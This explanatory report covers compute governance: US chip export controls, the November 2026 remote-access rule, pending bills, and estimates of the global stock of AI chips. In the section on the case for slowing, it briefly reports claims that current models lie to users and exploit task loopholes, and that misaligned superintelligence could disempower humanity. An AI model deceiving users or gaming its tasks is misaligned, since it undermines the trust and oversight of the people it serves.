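# Slowing advanced AI through chip export controls, compute tracking and legislation

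## What does it mean to slow AI through chips and law?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, depends on large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments can therefore influence how fast AI advances by deciding who may buy the chips, tracking where the chips are and what they compute, and setting legal limits on development. Researchers call the hardware side of this "compute governance". "Compute" means processing power, or the total number of operations used to train or run a system.

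The US first set broad limits on selling advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In 2026, people inside the industry called for slowing AI as a whole. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported in July that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. By mid-September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

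### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how the system turns an input into an output. In training, computers adjust the weights using vast amounts of data, much of it from the internet. Developers then refine the model, for example with people's ratings of its answers. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that training is the most compute-intensive part of development and typically occupies tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a single copy of the finished model needs relatively little hardware. The same chips can be used for both training and inference.

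The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and training runs in total FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × effective speed of each chip × seconds

A 30-day run on 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the data center chip the field uses as its standard for comparison, would take roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for one another, so this estimate assumes 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶.

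*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The cluster in the example would do that much work in under twelve days, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would need nearly four months. Within limits, then, developers can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. A legal cap on total FLOP applies however long the run takes, while a chip shortage mainly makes training slower.

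Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing speed. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per TPU. As a rough rule, halving the precision of the arithmetic doubles a chip's throughput, and the H100-equivalent count can differ between 8-bit and 16-bit number formats.

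### From design to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the five largest designers of AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, they had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and Nvidia's share of the computing capacity was over 66%. Most designers own no chip factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Huawei, which US export controls cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

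TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print its finest circuits, which have features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns of human extinction from superintelligence, gives a price of hundreds of millions of dollars per machine and a guess of over a decade for another country to replicate the supply chain. Catching up may take less time than that. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though with a significant loss of efficiency.

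An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data at high speed. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC mounts it beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a step called advanced packaging, because conventional packaging cannot provide dense enough connections. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

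Processor fabrication limited AI chip output less than memory and packaging did in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in those years, and could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. Memory and packaging had almost no spare capacity, so restricting either would have limited AI chip output faster than restricting fabrication. Fabrication may become a tighter constraint as newer chips such as Nvidia's Rubin take up more of the most advanced production lines.

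After packaging, manufacturers mount the chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, which go into data center racks, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The data center's owner may use the chips itself or rent them out over the internet. A few large cloud companies dominate the rental market. A company that cannot legally import a chip may still be able to use one abroad by renting it. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for some data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

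### Why chips and not data or algorithms

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues compare how easily an authority could control each, and rate compute high on every property they consider. These ratings are their own judgements, but they give concrete reasons for them.

Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. By March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, required about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, and its hardware had cost an estimated $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). An underground site would still need power. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a US military bunker whose diesel generators could probably run around 10,000 advanced chips.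 Running them continuously would take about one tank truck of fuel a day.

Chips also have a finite capacity, and whoever holds them can deny others access, as a last resort by cutting the power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use of it doesn't limit another's. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, but nobody has a good measure of a research team's talent. Few firms supply the chips, so a government has few to monitor.

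Controlling AI through chips has gaps. A satellite image of a data center does not show what the machines inside are computing, and most data centers also host work unrelated to AI. Some specialised models with dangerous uses need little compute. Chip controls are also much less effective once a model exists, since a thief can copy its weights and run them on modest hardware. For that reason, Sastry and colleagues want regulators to act on development as well as use, and they expect any serious regime to include both.

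### The case for slowing and the case against

The main reason people give for slowing AI is that developers may lose control of what they build. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code engineers write line by line, and nobody can yet adjust the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, could permanently disempower humanity if its goals were wrong. They point out that current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. They also warn of misuse, such as cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and of instability caused by automation too fast for economies to absorb or by military capabilities that reward whoever strikes first. They rely largely on expert opinion to judge the size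 of the danger. In a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave lower odds, and they were forecasting something without precedent, but few industries would accept even a far smaller risk of killing everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, argues more narrowly that capabilities should grow slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

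A slowdown would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. A country that slows may also hand the lead to one that does not. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states "would simply keep going". A government that can see and switch off the world's large computers also holds a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy and the centralisation of power among the risks of compute governance. Scher and colleagues concede that their own plan creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. Regulators may also make mistakes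 because they often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, as Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

The strength of the first objection depends on what a policy slows. A cap on research compute that leaves existing models in service gives up future cures and products, but the public keeps those it already has. The objection about the lead is much weaker if the rival verifiably slows too.

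### Three aims

Supporters of chip controls and legal limits want quite different things from them. The US government wants to slow a rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, presented its November rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around existing restrictions on sensitive American technology. Its mission statement includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". This aim does not require American companies to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

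Others want to slow everyone. The strictest approach is a treaty like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back artificial superintelligence. A milder one is Amodei's proposed "speed limit" for AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves, which ABC News describes as the hardest international agreement on his list. The two proposals differ greatly. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down. Anthropic's first concrete offer was to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on its successors.

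A pause until safety rules exist is also different, because it depends on an institution. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Supporters of a regulator need not support a pause. Under Amodei's June 2026 plan, an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration could block the release of an unsafe model, but companies would continue development while Congress set up the agency.

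In practice, the policies differ in what would end them. Controls against a rival last as long as the rivalry. The treaty halt would last until researchers know how to build ASI safely, which could take decades. A pause pending regulation ends once the regulator is ready, even if the technical problems are still unsolved.

The same policy can therefore serve one of these aims and harm another. Suppose Congress capped training runs at home and other countries did nothing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That would give officials some time to set up a regulator, but it would be a setback for anyone trying to keep the American lead.

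Export controls can make it easier for the United States to slow its own AI development. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times the compute, a lead of several years. On that view, American companies could run their research below full speed, keep deploying the models they have, and stay ahead. The ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which is closer to seven to one. The argument holds at either ratio, but only if the gap stays wide, so it treats export controls as a condition for the slowdown.

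The same controls do less to slow everyone, and may do harm. They change where chips go without necessarily changing how many exist. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, until new US rules effectively closed that market. American chip designers were expanding at the same time, and Epoch AI found that by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's supply. Memory that Chinese firms could no longer buy probably went into American chips, and new AI computing capacity worldwide has kept doubling about every nine months.

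A treaty would also need China's consent, and chip controls make a call for joint restraint easy to see as a tactic against China. Chinese experts whom Qi quotes in the state-run *Global Times* said that the American camps for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China. The controls give Chinese firms a strong reason to build their own supply chain, as Huawei has begun to do. TSMC, ASML and the governments with influence over them cannot withhold or count chips made in a separate supply chain, so whoever enforced a worldwide halt would have to find those chips by other means.

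## How do US export controls on AI chips work?

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the US government to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. BIS uses that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover AI chips as well as goods such as machine tools and encryption software. The EAR require sellers to get a licence before selling AI chips to China, rather than banning all such sales, and BIS decides how readily to grant licences.

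### When a seller needs a licence

The EAR apply to everything in the United States, to American-made goods wherever they are, and to some goods made abroad. The rules still apply after the first sale. Sending a chip from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and changing its user or its use within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require its own licence.

To find out whether an export needs a licence, the seller looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and servers that contain them under 4A090. The seller then checks which BIS country group the destination is in. The most important group for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).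 The chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

Other requirements depend on who the buyer is or what it will do with the item, whatever the destination. Many of these apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use. Under the EAR, this includes awareness of a high probability of such a user or use, and BIS can infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

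BIS reviews licence applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each rule sets a review policy, such as a presumption of denial or a case-by-case decision. A change in that policy can open or close a market even if the licence requirement stays the same.

### What counts as a controlled chip

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

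The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does 16-bit arithmetic at half that speed, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data with many zeros, but the TPP calculation doesn't use that figure. A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

The current limits come from a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023). Paragraph 3A090.a covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a range of weaker chips. The rule exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, including most gaming hardware.

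Without the density limit, a designer could get around the controls by dividing one powerful processor into several small chips, each below the 4,800 threshold, which the buyer could then connect.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | Controlled, just above the main limit |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Just below the limits |
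| H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Controlled |
| B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | Controlled |

TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory. That speed matters a great deal for inference, which means running a finished model, because the model has to read its weights repeatedly as it generates text. The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory, so it is poor for training but good for inference.

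### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Most AI chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, so BIS uses foreign direct product rules to control chips that are never exported from the United States. Under the advanced computing rule, a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 limits is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American design software and machines, so the rule covers chips from TSMC even when neither the designer nor the buyer is American.

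However, a contract manufacturer may not know that it is making an AI chip, because a Chinese designer could describe the chip as something weaker when ordering it. In January 2025 BIS responded by presuming that any advanced logic chip a factory or packaging company wants to export is a 3A090.a data center chip, unless the companies that handle the chip show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in a later notice that companies could overcome the presumption in three ways, all of which depended on the approval or authorisation of the chip's designer or packager.

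### Chipmaking equipment and memory

The chip limits would achieve little in the long run if China could make equivalent chips itself, so BIS also controls chipmaking equipment. Since October 2022 it has required licences for equipment bound for Chinese plants that make advanced chips. Processors count as advanced if they have three-dimensional transistors and features of roughly 16 nanometres or smaller. Americans also need a licence to help run or service these plants.

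In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US export controls to more types of equipment and added new foreign direct product rules for machines made outside the United States. These rules exempt machines from listed partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls. The United States therefore relies on the Dutch government to decide what ASML may sell to China.

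The same package extended controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area, a limit that all HBM then in production exceeded. The rules treat memory already packaged with a processor as part of the finished chip. Paragraph 3A090.c targets separate memory stacks, which Huawei and other Chinese designers need for their own processors.

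### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered chips that reached the equivalent of 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection limit, added limits based on performance density, and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new limits.

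The broadest version of the system never came into operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would each have received an allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule also introduced a control, 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. BIS left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, and Morrison Foerster describes the result as a long period of uncertainty about which parts were still valid.

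US policy on chip sales to China changed direction twice in 2025, while the technical limits stayed the same. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in effect stopped sales, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July officials said they would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

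In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. BIS turned this into a rule in January 2026, with conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, while Nvidia's newer B200 is over both.

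Sales must meet several further conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, so if Americans had bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese buyers could get at most 200,000. Production for China must not take factory capacity away from American customers. The buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check the chips before export, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

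The January rule made licences possible but did not itself approve any sales. US law keeps individual applications confidential, so the public knows about approvals mostly from what companies and officials choose to announce. Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 rule does not include a repeal of the H200 policy, which suggests that the case-by-case route is still open in December 2026. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months before it published the January rule. One government can reverse export controls this quickly, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to last for decades, as a treaty halt might require.

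### The November 2026 rule

These rules all governed the movement of chips, and for years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not count renting out computing power as an export. It took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore did not need a licence to rent H100s from a Malaysian company, but it did need one to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, a requirement BIS (2026) reaffirmed in guidance dated 31 May.

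*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The government used its authority under the 2018 act to put the rule into effect without consulting the public first. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

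#### Section 744.24

The new section 744.24 controls the shipment of chips to data centers that will rent out compute, but does not treat the renting itself as an export. A seller needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" amount of compute to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

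The rule text covers data centers "wherever located", although Johnson's report describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. The rule therefore covers a Norwegian company with a Chinese tenant, which an embargo on China alone would not have affected. It also covers indirect access, so a data center cannot avoid it by serving a Chinese customer through a reseller. Sellers and operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

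Section 744.24 covers chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090 and related software and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory. It has no *de minimis* exemption, which ordinarily excludes a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, in most cases up to 25%. A controlled American chip therefore remains subject to the rule even when a foreign manufacturer has built it into a much more expensive machine.

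The rule also applies after delivery, because data centers change customers. If an operator buys chips for European clients and later begins to provide significant compute to a Chinese firm, the change of use counts as an in-country transfer and the operator needs a licence. The requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original purchase.

Operators that already served such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would apply to future chips because these operators already have the old ones. For a company that plans to keep expanding, losing access to the next generation may be worse than a fine. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. Given what BIS had said since 2009, a company could reasonably have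 believed they were legal.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see in online shops and on social media, because it does not regard them as the same kind of threat. This exemption may be the hardest part of the rule to police, because the chips that rank videos for a Chinese social media company can also train its language models. An operator would have to know what its customer is running to distinguish the two uses.

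#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

Compute becomes "significant" above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP. The aggregate is the sum of the TPP of the individual chips, the same method that the federal licensing instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile use. For H100s the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data center could therefore provide Chinese firms with 757 H100s without a licence under this section. About 334 B200s would exceed the limit. Because the limit is set in terms of processing speed, it does not loosen as chips improve.

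At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 758 of them perform about 3 × 10¹⁷. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take

10²⁵ ÷ (758 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 382 days

At one rented site within the threshold, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take about two years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about five months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut both times by up to half. The threshold allows serious work but rules out competing at the frontier from one rented site, because few developers would spend two years training a model that was already out of date.

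To stop customers from renting just under the limit in many places, the rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot split one large cluster across ten buildings and count each separately. It is less clear how the rule applies when a Chinese firm rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and connects them itself. No single operator would know about the others, and an operator without knowledge is not in breach. Training one model across ten distant sites is slower and harder than training it at one, but inference is easy to split between sites. The firm could serve millions of users from ten small clusters, each drawing less than a megawatt.

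#### Five more countries and the foundries

The second part of the rule now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. This applies to all buyers except those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, who are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. The exemption covers only this licence rule, so an American cloud company in Singapore still comes under section 744.24 if it rents too much compute to Chinese firms.

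The two parts combine as follows for new shipments of H100s, leaving aside any other restrictions on a particular buyer:

| Owner and location of the data center | Customer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, Norway | Any | Yes, since November 2023 |
| Norwegian company, Norway | Chinese firm renting 5,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Norwegian company, Norway | Chinese firm renting 500 H100s | No |
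| Malaysian company, Malaysia | Malaysian firms only | Yes, because of the destination |
| US company, Malaysia | Malaysian firms only | No, if the seller files the required reports |
| US company, Malaysia | Chinese firm renting 5,000 H100s | Yes, under section 744.24 |

The table omits data centers in the United States because chips that stay in the country are not exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. The US government would at least know where those chips are and could order their power cut off, but this is still a large exception if the aim is to keep compute from Chinese AI developers.

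Governments that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system, according to BIS. These threats matter because BIS has few means of inspecting data centers in other countries and needs local authorities to cooperate.

The rule also tightens the presumption for chip factories. Designers based in places where advanced chips require a licence, or with a parent company there, now have fewer ways to show that their product is not a data center processor. BIS wants to stop Chinese-owned designers from using offices in third countries to get advanced chips made.

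BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and 4E091, the control on model weights. A company that trains a model on controlled chips may now generally send the finished weights abroad without the licence that 4E091 would have required. According to Morrison Foerster, the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing keeps the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule gave it, and a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips also remains.

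### Bills in Congress

Two bills would put parts of this system on a firmer legal basis. One, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could control remote access to a chip much as it controls the chip's export. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. The November rule overlaps with the bill but does not make it redundant. BIS currently regulates cloud rental by controlling shipments of the hardware, so it has little power over chips that never leave the United States. With authority over access itself, BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of a data center in Texas. A statute would also be harder than a rule for a court or a later administration to undo.

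The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would press allied governments to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines for Chinese factories. If they did not do so by a deadline set by the US, it would extend US controls to foreign-made machines. This would replace much of the current reliance on Dutch and Japanese decisions. The bill mainly targets the older lithography machines that ASML can still sell to China under Dutch rules. Chinese manufacturers use these machines to make AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

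Neither bill had become law by 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed both as pending. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and the House vote on the remote access bill would no longer count.

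## How well can the world's AI chips be counted?

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate how many exist, who owns them and where they are. They use company accounts, customs records, satellite images and, for smuggled chips, court documents and news reports. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group with separate databases of chip sales, owners, users and imports.

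### Counting from company accounts

Most estimates start from money:

chips sold = revenue from chips ÷ average price per chip

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI does this for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from data center computing every quarter. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's share by its price, taken from press and analyst reports.

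Price is the least certain input when estimating chip counts from revenue, because large buyers negotiate discounts in private. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to its Hopper generation, the H100 and H200. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, not counting China. As a check on the method, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Since a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the processing speed of a Hopper H100, the total computing power it estimates is only about 7% below the total implied by Huang's figures. The Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly after a corrected version of the model estimated more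 chips than Nvidia had disclosed.

Google does not publish how many of its TPU chips it buys. Broadcom, which handles their production, reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and said custom processors made up roughly two-thirds of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. To find the price, You and colleagues estimate what a TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. At a 60% gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

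This method also requires guessing which TPU generation Google was buying each quarter. When You and colleagues revised their guesses in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36%.

Epoch AI uses data center construction to estimate the number of Amazon's chips. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment going up, which indicates how much power a site can use and therefore roughly how many chips it can hold. From these images and Amazon's own statements, You and colleagues estimate that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. They judge that these sites hold about half of all Trainium2 chips, which puts the total at 2 to 3 million. The 1.3 million is a solid minimum, but the total depends heavily on that judgement.

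Construction evidence is harder to get in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on large clusters as lower bounds. Analysts can still measure some individual sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's output is also disputed. An estimate by You and colleagues, which combines analysts' reports, is that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely within China's supply chain. Even if all of those were Huawei's better model, they would equal about 160,000 H100s, which is far below the interval, so the interval does not reflect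 the full disagreement among the sources.

Analysts can also check estimates of chip sales by comparing the memory, packaging and wafers those sales would require with what suppliers produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this as a validation of the sales model.

### The world total

Google owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly 25% of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which implies a total of about 20 million. For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

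The total covers delivered chips, some of which wait weeks or months for installation. It leaves out chips from smaller designers and does not subtract retired chips, though most of the stock is too new for retirements to matter much.

The stock is growing so fast that the date of an estimate matters as much as its margin of error. New capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock grew at that rate in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. An error of 1.5 times in either direction equals about five months of growth. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster rate of 3.3 times a year, but that is the average since 2022 and includes the surge of 2023.

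The count also depends on the unit. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which is a poor guide to its memory or its connections to other chips. By Epoch's newer measure of inference, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents even though the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

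### Owners, users and countries

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. To get these shares, Epoch AI divides its sales totals among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and reports of large purchases. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the shares are more reliable than the absolute numbers, because an error in the total number of Nvidia chips moves every owner's figure in the same direction.

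The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.58 million, with an interval of 1 to 2.5 million. The intervals overlap so much that either company could have been using more.

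Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. Analysts can trace chips from Taiwan's export records because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Chips that Huawei makes in China do not cross a border, so Epoch AI adds separate estimates of domestic production. China's share is about 18% when analysts count chips instead of computing power, because Chinese buyers have had to rely on less powerful chips.

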